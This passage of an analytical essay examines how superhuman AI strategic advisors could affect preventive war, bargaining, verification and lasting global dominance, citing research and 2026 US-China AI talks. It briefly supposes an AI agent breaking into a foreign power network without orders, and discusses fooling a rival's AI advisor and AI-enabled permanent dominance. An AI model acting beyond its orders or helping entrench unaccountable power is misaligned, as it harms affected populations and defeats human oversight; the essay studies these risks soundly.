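The argument also depends on how much rivals fear being second. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* shows that the argument starts from a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone. A government that expected only to lose some trade negotiations would be very unlikely to bomb a data centre to prevent that.

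### Belief in an overwhelming lead

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that it is dangerous to believe whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, because this belief drives an all-out race that threatens American security. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry harder to cripple and develop ways to counter enemy forces that use AI, so that it can "ride out" whatever happens, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

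This idea comes from the Cold War, when the superpowers' rivalry became more stable. Missiles that could survive a surprise attack, for example, gave each side less reason to launch one. Resilience would help in the same way here. Suppose B expects A's advisor to raise A's chance of winning to 0.9, but B could hold it to 0.75 by dispersing its forces and building up reserves. B could then get between 15 and 35 from a settlement next year, so some peaceful agreements would be better for it than fighting now. More resilient data centres in A would also help, because an attack on them would be less likely to work.

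The RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) support the idea that belief matters. Participants considered how the American government should respond to news about AGI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. People who already favoured aggressive policies may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage, so the exercises do not prove that the belief caused the aggression. They do suggest that exaggerating what an advisor can do might be dangerous even if the advisor itself is safe.

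### Reasons to wait

A well-advised leader can sometimes find a settlement that a poorly advised one would miss. In the earlier negotiation, for example, a precise estimate of B's limit removed a one-in-four chance of war. One-sided advice tends to prevent wars caused by private information but to make wars caused by commitment problems more likely.

The danger from the commitment problem is small if the advantage is small. If Weisiger is right that even perfect advice would bring limited gains against an advanced army, A's chance of winning might rise only from 0.6 to 0.65. B would then get between 25 and 45 from a settlement next year. It would prefer to wait unless it expected to do badly in the bargaining.

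Nuclear weapons also reduce the motive by making war more costly. If war cost each side 40 instead of 10, fighting now would be worth nothing to B (0.4 × 100 − 40), so B would lose nothing by waiting, even if A's chance of winning were about to rise to 0.9. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear states. Conquering a nuclear state would remain extremely difficult, and such a state could respond to threats against its vital interests by creating nuclear risks of its own. He therefore sees less reason to take extreme measures out of fear that China will get AGI first.

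China may have little interest in attacking American AI. Mueller suggests that its leaders might be content to let the Americans get there first, then copy the work and put it to better use. An attack would damage the research they hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use a system built by a private company.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of the estimates, and Burdette and others at RAND at the low end. The low end looks more convincing for major nuclear powers when the advantage is only better advice. Sabotage is more likely than war between them, because the attacker would lose less by it. The risk of war would be greater between two non-nuclear rivals of similar strength if one expected a powerful ally to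 lend the other an advisor within months.

### An advantage nobody can count

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments are therefore likely to disagree about how it changes the balance of power, and both may enter a war expecting to win.

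Advice is even harder to measure than most uses of AI. A satellite photograph of a large data centre doesn't show whether a president follows the advice produced there. B might try to judge A's advisor by results, and suspect superhuman help if A won eight of ten evenly matched disputes. But a state without such help would win at least eight about 5% of the time by chance. B would also have to decide whether A won because of its advisor or because of a talented foreign minister.

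Overestimating the advisor could cause a pointless war. If B wrongly believes that A's chance will rise to 0.9, it fights for an expected 30 when it could have had between 30 and 50 in peace. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. A foreign government might similarly assume that every advanced American model is already advising the president, even if he uses none of them.

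Underestimating the advisor can be just as dangerous. If A's chance of winning has risen to 0.9 and B still thinks it is 0.6, A will insist on at least 80 and B will concede no more than 70. A could try to convince B by inviting B's generals to play war games against the advisor, but the generals might learn how to beat it.

A state's reasons to reveal or hide its advisor also change over time. While A is still developing its advisor, it has reason to play down the advisor's abilities so that B does not attack. Once the advisor is in use, A has reason to boast about it so that B makes concessions. A state with a mediocre advisor would boast too, so B has little reason to believe anything A says about its advisor.

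In her chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because he thinks racing makes companies and governments cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also fits AI advisors poorly, because the ambiguity would continue after one arrived. The state without the advisor still could not tell how good it was.

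### Can a state prove its restraint?

Patell and Guest explore how the United States could convince other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An ordinary promise is weak, because greater power makes it more tempting to break. Suppose state A has promised state B to keep to a split of 60 for itself and 40 for B. Once A's chance of winning a war reaches 0.9, it could demand between 80 and 100, so it could gain up to 40 by breaking its promise. The promise would be fully convincing only if the penalty for breaking it were larger than 40. A bad reputation might not be a large enough penalty for a state that no longer needed anyone's cooperation. Intentions can also change, since a president who makes the promise sincerely may lose the next election.

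Making a sacrifice in advance to show peaceful intent does not help much either. An aggressive government would make the same sacrifice as readily as a peaceful one, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until its AI is ready.

Patell and Guest see more promise in a deposit that A would lose if it broke its word. A could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, and use them remotely. If A attacked anyone, that country could seize or destroy the chips. But even a deposit too large to be politically possible today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. The arrangement also suits an advisor less well than AI that needs a huge data centre, because A could keep a copy of the advisor on a few chips at home.

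Developers could also train models to respect other countries' sovereignty and refuse to help dominate them. They cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and anyone with access to a model's weights can easily undo the training. Planning a defence also requires much the same skill as planning an attack, so a state would have to give up much of its advisor's value to make it harmless.

Even if A did this, B would have to check that the systems it knew about were harmless and that A had no others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a technology that might help. Each AI chip would come with a second processor that could prove what the chip had done and restrict what it could do in future. Rivals could design this processor together, or each supply their own and have the chip lock itself whenever the two disagreed. International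 inspectors would watch the factories, and a registry would track the chips.

The inspectors would also test finished chips at random, perhaps one in every thousand. This test would have a 63% chance of catching at least one rigged chip if someone had slipped 1,000 into production, but a 1.6% chance if they had slipped in only sixteen, which is enough to run an advisor. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of computing power would probably escape the system, and that compromising a single device might be enough to smuggle out a powerful model.

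Hardware guarantees are therefore better at limiting the training of new models than the use of existing ones, and the technology may take several years to develop. A state could perhaps prove that it is not training a much better advisor, even if it might never be able to prove that it has no superhuman advisor at all. Limits on training could still help keep the peace, because B's motive for preventive war comes from the jump it expects next year.

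Limits on force may also be easier to prove than limits on advice. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could require its leaders to consult Congress before a first strike. More speculatively, it could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. A could also keep its army well away from B's border. The advisor might still recommend an invasion, but A would need time to prepare, which would give B some warning.

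These measures can work without reassuring B completely. Patell and Guest note that a rival may doubt that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it against the rival. Suppose B would get 40 next year if A did not exploit a new advantage, and 10 if it did. B should wait as long as it thinks the chance of exploitation is below one in three. If B thinks each of the three steps is 70% likely, the combined chance is 34% (0.7³), and it attacks. If A's measures reduce only the last step to 60%, the combined chance falls to 29%, and B waits.

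## Would advisors on both sides reduce misjudgement?

Good advisors on both sides would probably prevent some wars, because two governments that judge the odds alike can usually find a settlement both prefer to fighting. They would do much less to prevent wars that happen because a leader is bluffing or wants to fight. They would also create new ways for a crisis to go wrong.

### Misperception and miscalculation

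Misperception is a mistaken belief about a rival, for example about its strength or aims. Miscalculation is a mistaken prediction of an action's consequences. In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) uses "misperception" for both, but his examples show why the difference matters.

American leaders misperceived China in 1950. As American troops in Korea moved towards the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson believed that China would stay out because it knew the United States was no threat. When China attacked, American leaders took this as proof of hostility, though fear would have explained it. The Vietnam War involved miscalculation. The United States fought partly because it expected a defeat to spread communism across South-East Asia and ruin its reputation for resolve. Jervis thinks neither happened, though communists did take over Laos and Cambodia.

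Jervis believes that states overestimate each other's hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders know that their own intentions are peaceful and assume that everyone else knows it. India, watching from outside, understood China's fears in 1950, but when China attacked India in 1962, Indian leaders believed they had done nothing to provoke it. An advisor that could show leaders how their own troop movements look from the other capital would correct a common mistake. If both sides had one, each side's precautions would be less likely to alarm the other.

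It is harder to say how many wars this would prevent. Jervis suspects that Germany would have fought in 1914 even if it had known that it would face Britain as well as France and Russia. But all the governments expected a short war, and he thinks they would have made concessions if they had foreseen four years of fighting. In that case, correcting their forecasts of the war's length would have helped more than correcting Germany's view of who it would face.

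Better understanding would not have prevented war in 1939. If Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him sooner, and if he had understood them, he might have found a better way to fight. Historians also study wars more than peaceful relations, so they don't know whether states at peace see each other any more accurately. A long list of errors before a war does not prove that the errors caused it.

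### When both sides are too optimistic

The best-known link between misjudgement and war is mutual optimism, in which both sides expect to do so well by fighting that no settlement satisfies both. Suppose again that A and B dispute a prize worth 100, that war costs each side 10, and that A's true chance of winning is 0.6. If A thinks its chance is 0.8, it demands at least 70. If B thinks A's chance is only 0.5, it concedes at most 60. The table shows what happens if an advisor corrects one estimate or both.

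| Who has a good advisor | A demands at least | B concedes at most | Possible settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 60 | None |
| Only B | 70 | 70 | Exactly 70 |
| Only A | 50 | 60 | 50–60 |
| Both | 50 | 70 | 50–70 |

One advisor can therefore be enough to make peace possible, especially if it advises the side that had misjudged more. A second advisor, on the other side, widens the range of settlements that both would prefer to war, so peace remains possible even if they make more mistakes of other kinds.

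The advisors do not have to be perfect to ensure that a settlement exists. With these costs, one exists unless A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by more than 0.2. Suppose each government's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.2 of the truth, and the two errors are independent. The gap will then exceed 0.2 one time in eight. If advisors halved the largest possible error to 0.1, the gap would never exceed 0.2, so a settlement would always exist.

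### Should rivals learn from each other's confidence?

Some theorists doubt that mutual optimism can cause war between rational states. Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) explains why with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. If either refuses, nobody wins or pays.

A player who considered only her own die would play with a 4, 5 or 6. But Alice can work out that Bob will refuse with a 3 or less, so if she has a 4, the best she can hope for is a tie. She should refuse, and so should Bob if he has a 4. The same reasoning then rules out playing with a 5. That leaves only the 6s, and two 6s tie, so both players would pay the fee for nothing and they never play, whatever their numbers are.

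On this view, rival states should reason in the same way. If B is willing to fight, A should infer that B knows something encouraging, and lower its estimate of its own chances. Fey and Ramsay prove that this rules out war by mutual optimism if war requires both sides to be willing and either can choose a settlement until the last moment. Their result holds even if leaders make certain mistakes, such as taking some information at face value.

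Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that the second condition is unrealistic because it lets one state impose peace on another that would rather fight. They test the idea with a model in which a state satisfied with the status quo can always stop a war by using a hotline to continue negotiations. That state concedes nothing and keeps making unacceptable offers, and its rival can do nothing about it. A real rival would lose patience and attack.

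They argue that mutual optimism causes war through the gamble described earlier, in which a state that thinks its rival is probably weak demands more than a strong rival would concede. In their model, war happens only if one state is optimistic enough to gamble and the other is strong enough to refuse. An advisor that could tell a government how strong its rival was would remove the need to gamble.

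Slantchev and Tarar are more convincing on whether mutual optimism can cause war, because a state does not need its rival's consent to attack. But a good advisor should still do what Fey and Ramsay describe and consider that a rival's confidence may be evidence of its strength. Governments often dismiss a confident rival as foolish or bluffing. An advisor that gave this evidence its proper weight would make mutual optimism rarer, though one that gave it too much weight would be easy to bluff.

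Historical evidence has not settled the argument. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* explains that researchers often infer how optimistic leaders were only after a war has begun, and these inferences are hard to check.

### What spy satellites did for peace

Reconnaissance satellites offer the closest thing to a test of whether better knowledge on both sides reduces conflict. In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) compared how often pairs of states had military disputes with many casualties between 1950 and 2010. Such disputes were significantly less likely when either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did.

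The study therefore covers possession by one side as well as by both, which makes it unusually relevant to advisors. The abstract does not give the size of the effect, and a statistically significant effect can still be small. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke say the result holds after they control for each state's power, the distance between the two, alliances and existing rivalries. It is still hard to separate the effect of satellites from the effects of everything else that comes with them. For example, the first two countries to have satellites, the United States and the Soviet Union, also had enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other.

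The history of the Cold War makes the result more plausible. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) describes how little the US government knew about the Soviet Union in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Some American maps of the country dated from the time of the tsars, and one intelligence report contained an admission that it was "educated guesswork". American officials came to believe that the US was falling behind in long-range bombers, and some senior officers wanted to strike first. Satellites later let each side count the other's weapons and check that it was keeping to arms treaties.

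President Eisenhower tried to achieve some of this by agreement in 1955, when he proposed that each country let the other's aircraft photograph its territory. The Soviet leader, Khrushchev, refused. Soviet spies were already learning plenty about the United States, so Moscow had less to gain. A government with a good advisor might similarly see little reason to help its rival become better informed.

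Early and Gartzke's explanation depends on satellites being visible. A spy who finds a gap in an enemy's defences has to keep it secret, because the enemy would close the gap if it knew. The spy's government can make little use of the finding in negotiations, so it is tempted to attack. But everyone knows satellites are watching, and it is hard to hide an army from them. An attacker therefore expects to lose the advantage of surprise, and a state at an obvious disadvantage usually makes concessions instead of fighting. Early and Gartzke add that new technology rarely has a clear effect on how often states fight because governments adjust their bargains to it.

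An AI advisor could make an attack less likely or more likely. If it helped a government interpret satellite pictures that its rival knew it had, the rival would have even less hope of surprising it. If it found a hidden weakness in the rival's defences, the government would be tempted to attack, just as it would if a spy had reported the weakness. If each state's advisor found a weakness in the other, both states could become more willing to attack.

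Even satellites have sometimes helped the attacker or failed to deter one. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, France stopped selling it satellite images, and the United States briefly had a monopoly on them. *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes* credits this monopoly with helping the Americans win the war that followed. In 2022 Russia could not hide its army gathering around Ukraine, and the United States and Britain predicted the invasion in some detail. Many observers thought Putin was bluffing, but he invaded. Gartzke and Early, writing for 360info, compare the invasion to a crime committed in front of a security camera.

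### What good advice would not cure

States would still have reasons to bluff. In the earlier example where B would lose either 10 or only 2 by fighting, a weak B that convinced A it was tough would keep 38 instead of 30. B's advisor would help it bluff, while A's advisor would try to detect the bluff. More skill on both sides might leave A no better informed than before.

Even reading a rival's private messages does not fully solve this problem. In the 1870s Disraeli's British government greatly exaggerated Russia's ambitions, and Jervis cites a historian who thought the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador would have reassured even the most suspicious minister. But if the Russians had known the British were reading the telegrams, they could have written reassuring ones while planning something else. A peaceful state can therefore benefit from having a rival's spies in its government, as long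 as the rival thinks the state doesn't know about them.

Commitment problems would also remain. If both sides' advisors improved together, neither side would have to fear a sudden jump in the quality of the other's advice, but B might still fear that A's economy or army would grow much faster than its own.

Some disputes are about things that neither side will give up. Jervis thinks the growing hostility between Japan and the United States before 1941 revealed a conflict that already existed. Japan's leaders regarded the loss of their dominance in China as national ruin, and the United States preferred war to letting them keep it. Advisors on both sides might have looked for a trade that nobody had considered, but they could not have changed what either government wanted.

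A leader may also want a war for reasons unrelated to the prize. A Russian minister is said to have hoped for "a quick and victorious war" to unite the country just before Russia fought Japan in 1904. Suppose A's leader expects a war to be worth 25 to him in popularity. He will then demand at least 75 (60 − 10 + 25), while B will concede no more than 70. Even if both sides know the odds perfectly, there is no settlement that both would accept.

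A state can even choose a war it expects to lose. Jervis suggests it might do so for honour, or to show other countries that it will fight when its position is weak. Good advice would make such choices better informed, but the state might still choose war.

### New dangers

Two advisors could make the same mistake. Their developers may have trained them on much the same books and websites, and Chinese developers have allegedly trained their models on answers from American models. Some shared errors would not make war more likely. If both advisors put A's chance of winning at 0.7 when it was really 0.6, B would get a worse deal than it should, but the two sides would still agree on a range from 60 to 80.

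An error about the cost of war would be much more dangerous. If both advisors thought a war would cost each side 2 instead of 10, the range would seem to run from 58 to 62. A difference of more than 0.04 between their estimates of A's chance would then eliminate it. Governments made this kind of error in 1914, when they all expected a short war. Both advisors might also believe that a threatened government usually backs down. Each would then recommend standing firm and expect the other side to give way.

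Consulting models from several developers would not reveal an error that all the models shared, so a government would still need people whose job was to question the common view.

The second danger is deception designed for a particular advisor. If A knows that B relies on a certain open-weight model, A can download the same model and test thousands of versions of a planned troop movement on it until it rates one as harmless. A could never run such tests on B's generals. B can protect itself by keeping its choice of model secret or by trusting the model less, but trusting it less also makes it harder for A to convince B that a genuine exercise is harmless.

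Speed is the third danger. In the future Mazarr imagines, leaders may be afraid to take back control because the exchanges between AI strategists are too fast for them to follow. More exchanges also mean more opportunities for error. The crisis of 1914 lasted 37 days from the assassination in Sarajevo to Britain's entry into the war. If each move in a crisis of that length had a 0.1% chance of causing a disastrous misunderstanding, the total risk would be about 4% with one move a day and 77% with 40. If AI made each move ten times safer, the risk with 40 moves a day would still be 14%.

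These percentages are invented, and fast exchanges could also correct misunderstandings sooner. The danger arises mainly when governments let their systems act without approval. If the advisors only make recommendations, exchanges can move no faster than leaders can read those recommendations, unless the leaders approve everything immediately.

### Mediators and shared advisors

A neutral AI mediator could in principle help two governments, A and B, settle without revealing their secrets to each other. Each would tell the mediator in confidence the worst terms it would accept. If A said it needed at least 50 and B said it could concede up to 70, the mediator would propose 60. But A could get 64 by claiming that it needed at least 58, and B has a similar reason to understate what it could concede. If A claimed to need 62 and B claimed that it could concede only 58, the mediator would report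 that no settlement was possible, even though both would have accepted anything from 50 to 70.

The mediator would do better if it could check these claims against each side's military files. Few governments would allow that, and they would have good reason to ask who built the mediator. When the United States mediated at Camp David, its codebreakers were reading the telegrams of Sadat's delegation.

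A shared advisor that worked only from open evidence would be easier to accept. Both governments could inspect the same open-weight model, run their own copies, and ask it whether satellite pictures showed an exercise or preparations for an attack. This could bring their estimates closer if they had been reading the same evidence differently. It might also give them some of the outsider's view that India had in 1950. Neither side would learn what the other was hiding, and any mistake in the model would affect both, so the advisor would suit narrow questions whose answers people could check.

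Another proposal is to use AI to detect lies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that much better lie detection could give states more confidence in what foreign leaders say they intend. A leader would have to agree to the test, and passing it would prove only that they were sincere that day. The essay also warns that openness about AI can backfire, because a country that learns more about a rival's progress may fear that rival more.

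### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Crisis channels are the only one of these ideas that the two leading AI powers have begun to adopt. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for communicating about incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, except that Beijing called the dialogue one on AI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not mean that the two countries are negotiating about superhuman systems.

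According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them. He also expected the two countries to warn each other directly about serious incidents.

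Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites China's official news agency, which reported a more general call from Xi for the two countries to keep AI under human control. On the same day, Trump rejected global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

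The channel could be useful in an accident. Suppose an AI agent belonging to an American company broke into a Chinese power network without orders. Beijing would have to decide quickly whether Washington was responsible. A call from Washington would help, but a government that had ordered the attack would also claim it was an accident, so American officials would need to send records that Chinese experts could check. The two governments could agree in advance on what those records should contain.

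The agreement on military decisions addresses the danger of speed only if "involved" means more than pressing a button. Otherwise, an officer who approves 40 recommendations a day without time to read them would count as involved in every one. A stronger rule would set a minimum time for a person to consider any move that could lead to fighting. But neither side would want to keep to this rule if it thought the other was breaking it, and each would find it very hard to tell from outside whether the other's commanders were waiting the required time.

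Governments on both sides may reduce misjudgement by exchanging methods for testing their AI advisors. If both ran the same simulated crises on their own models, they could learn whether the models shared a tendency to underestimate the losses a war would bring or to predict that the other side would back down. They could compare these results without revealing their models' weights or any military plans. Each government would have less reason to disclose a weakness found only in the other's model, since it might be able to exploit that weakness in a war.

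## Could a lead in advice make one power's dominance permanent?

Lock-in is a distribution of power that no rival can realistically reverse. Better advice could contribute to it but is very unlikely to produce it alone. The leader would need its advantage to keep growing, and would then have to use it to hold everyone else back. A lead is much more likely to last only some years, or to leave states without advanced AI of their own dependent on those that have it.

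### The argument for lock-in

A superhuman advisor helps a government choose better investments in research, energy and chips. The country's economy then grows faster and its AI improves faster, which gives the government an even better advisor. After enough rounds, the country is so far ahead that it can stop rivals from catching up.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy from inside or outside. It could be a dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom thought that a power with a decisive lead in AI could prevent others from catching up, and that the resulting singleton "might be perpetually stable".

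In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the Gulf War of 1991, an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. If progress ran ten times as fast, a lead of two or three years would give the same advantage. A four-month lead would equal only about three years of ordinary progress, but Aschenbrenner argues that if AI improved very rapidly, even a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from something far better.

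Others make weaker claims. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, hopes that democracies may turn their lead into a "durable advantage" and an "eternal 1991". In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) said that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon or shift the balance of power. But he shared Horowitz's view that adoption matters more than invention, and he did not argue that any advantage would be permanent. His testimony drew on a paper he wrote with his RAND colleague Joel Predd.

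Better advice can make one state's dominance permanent only if its lead grows and each round of gains arrives before rivals can respond. Rivals must also be unable to copy the leader's AI or combine against it. The leader must choose to suppress them and keep control of its own AI while it does so. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945 and did not use force to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, so a leading state will not necessarily choose suppression.

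Writers often treat three different outcomes as one. A lasting lead means that one state stays ahead for decades, as the United States has done in many technologies. Global dominance means that it can impose its will on all other states, which is roughly what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Irreversible dominance means that nobody can ever end that dominance. The Gulf War shows that even a large technological lead does not guarantee the power to impose one's will. The coalition's technology was overwhelming, yet Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

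### Would the lead last?

Small differences in growth rates take a long time to matter. Suppose the leader starts with 30% of world output and all other countries grow at the same, slower rate.

| Leader's yearly gain on its rivals | Its size after 20 years, relative to a rival that started equal | Years until it outproduces all the others combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.10 times | 170 |
| 1% | 1.22 times | 85 |
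| 5% | 2.65 times | 17 |
| 20% | 38 times | 5 |

Advice alone could probably produce only the growth gap in the first or second row. A debater in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out that American growth has stayed at about 2% a year for more than a century, through electricity, modern chemistry and computers. Better policy has added far more than a percentage point to growth in poor countries. China's economy grew by over 9% a year for decades after the reforms of 1978, but China was abandoning very bad policies and adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. A rich country at the forefront of technology can do neither. If better advice raised its growth by between half a point and one point, that would be a great success, but it would account for only a tenth to a fifth of a five-point gap.

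The rest would have to come from AI doing the work itself. A growth model from RAND, covering 2025 to 2045, suggests that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. A rival that gained nothing from AI in those twenty years would end up about half the leader's size, but no major power is likely to gain nothing. Aschenbrenner's expectation of growth in the tens of percent is more speculative. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers nine objections to such forecasts and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive, but concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted. It also leaves open how much superhuman abilities are worth economically.

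The research group Forethought argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that accelerating growth lets the leading country pull further ahead, while countries growing at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. Suppose two countries follow the same growth path, one a year behind the other. The leader is ahead by as much as it grew in the past year. At 3% growth, its lead stays at 3%. If growth rises to 30%, so does the lead, and if output doubles every year, the leader is twice as large. At that pace, a four-month lag would make it only 26% larger. To become a hundred times as large as a rival one year behind, the leader would have to grow a hundredfold within that year. Forethought concludes that the leader could outgrow the whole world, but only if it tried hard to.

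Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on whether feedback adds to it faster than the follower catches up. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models this process between two economies. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use generates experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Copying by the follower and the time needed to build capital counteract this feedback. In a much simpler version, suppose the leader is 10% ahead, feedback adds 30% to its lead each year and copying removes 20%. The lead then grows by a tenth each year, to 67% after twenty years. If copying removes 40% instead, the lead shrinks to about 1% over the same period.

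Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions and found that a lead reinforced itself in some but not in others. Reinvestment alone can produce a self-reinforcing lead, even without AI that rapidly improves itself. In that case, a follower that acts early can often delay or avoid it. The model assumes that AGI can perfectly replace human workers and that nobody loses control of it, and both assumptions favour the leader. A strategic advisor could help the leader decide where to reinvest, but a slightly worse advisor would still make a follower more likely to notice the danger in time.

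AI development itself already provides a little evidence. Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction, in a pitch to investors, that the companies with the best models of 2025/26 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up later. In 2026, open-weight models were still only months behind the best. The prediction also concerned later rounds of development, so it may yet come true, but there is no sign of it so far.

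### Why Britain lost control of the cables

Britain's telegraph cables gave it an information lead that lasted for decades. In 1892 British companies owned about two-thirds of the world's undersea cables. They also owned most of the ships that could lay cable, and they bought the gum for insulation mainly through Singapore, a British colony. Income from old cables paid for new ones, as in Sytsma's model.

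The cables were useful in war. Within hours of entering the First World War, Britain cut Germany's Atlantic cables. In 1917 its codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The telegram had travelled over an American diplomatic line that passed through Britain, and its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

But Britain could not use this power without alarming other countries. When it censored foreign messages during the Boer War, which began in 1899, France and Germany put more money into their own cables. American companies also laid more, and by the 1920s Britain's share had fallen to about half. Short-wave radio, which no navy could cut, then began to carry messages across oceans much more cheaply.

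Inventing the next technology first helps a leader keep its position only if that technology is at least as hard to copy as the last one. This limits the argument, made by believers in lock-in, that AI differs from a cable network because it can improve itself, so the leader would also be the first to invent whatever came next. Britain was a leader in radio as well as cables, and Marconi's company, based there, built the short-wave system that undercut the cables. Britain still lost control, because any country could put up its own transmitters. Model weights are easier to copy than cables, but the factories that make advanced chips are much harder to copy.

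### Could the others combine?

Even a state that kept its lead would face the combined resources of all the others. In the table, a leader gaining 1% a year remains smaller than the rest of the world for 85 years. Other states could pool their money, chips and researchers. They could also refuse to supply the leader, since no country makes everything that advanced AI needs. The best chip-printing machines come from the Netherlands, and many of the best chips come from Taiwan.

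A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Forethought's post thinks that even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months. This assumes that nobody attacks or effectively blockades it. The commenter adds that spying and leaks happen at a human pace, too slowly to keep up with a rapidly improving AI. That is true of know-how, but a thief can copy a finished model as quickly as any other file.

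Coalitions often fail, however, because each member would prefer the others to bear the burden. By 221 BC, the Chinese state of Qin had conquered its six main rivals one at a time, although together they had been stronger. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote more than a century later, an advisor called Fan Ju told Qin's king to befriend distant states and attack those nearby. Qin also bribed its rivals' ministers.

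This kind of diplomacy is probably the most important way advice could contribute to global dominance. A superhuman advisor could work out which member of a coalition was most tempted to leave and what it would accept. If a rival bloc had five members and needed all of them, the advisor would need to win over only one. The other members' advisors could warn them, but a government that understands the danger may still take a good offer. Britain's censorship frightened everyone at once, and the leader would have to avoid doing the same.

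Nuclear weapons are a more dependable obstacle to permanent dominance than coalitions. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that before 1945 a state's ability to resist invasion depended largely on the size of its economy. Today North Korea, with a tiny economy and 7% of America's population, can deter an American invasion, and American superiority has not stopped it from developing nuclear weapons. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and crises between nuclear states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A leading state that produced half the world's goods could still lose such a crisis to a state that cared more about the outcome.

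Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome this too, by finding submarines and mobile launchers, sabotaging them with tiny drones and shooting down any remaining missiles. Fearon answers that nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and that the defender could add decoys or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. I think Fearon's doubts are justified, because an attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, independently, would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. If Aschenbrenner is right, the breakthrough would come from science and weapons and depend little on advice.

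### Dominance that never ends

Qin's dynasty collapsed about fifteen years after it conquered its rivals. A state's dominance can end when rulers die, heirs change course, soldiers refuse orders or subjects rebel. Aschenbrenner argues that AI could remove these threats. A dictator with obedient robot police, constant surveillance and good lie detection would not need to fear a coup or an uprising. AI systems do not age, and their owners can copy them exactly, so an advisor might keep a government committed to its founders' aims for centuries.

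A lead in advice is the best reason to think that one power's dominance might become permanent when it never has before, but permanence is a demanding standard. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To make its rule effectively irreversible, a regime would have to cut that yearly risk almost to zero and keep it there.

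Amadori and colleagues note that a state might win the AI race and still be unable to keep itself stable. An advisor could reduce that risk by warning of plots or suggesting reforms, but it could not arrest anyone, and whoever controlled its instructions would have a new way to seize power. A policy that never changed would also become less suitable as conditions changed.

In Bostrom's account, rivals, emigration and better ideas from abroad usually correct a failing state. This supports arguments both for and against permanence. A bad singleton would have no rivals to overtake it, so it could survive mistakes that would ruin an ordinary state, but it would also have nobody to learn from. No power has ever ruled the whole world, so history can't show how long one would last.

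### States with no frontier AI

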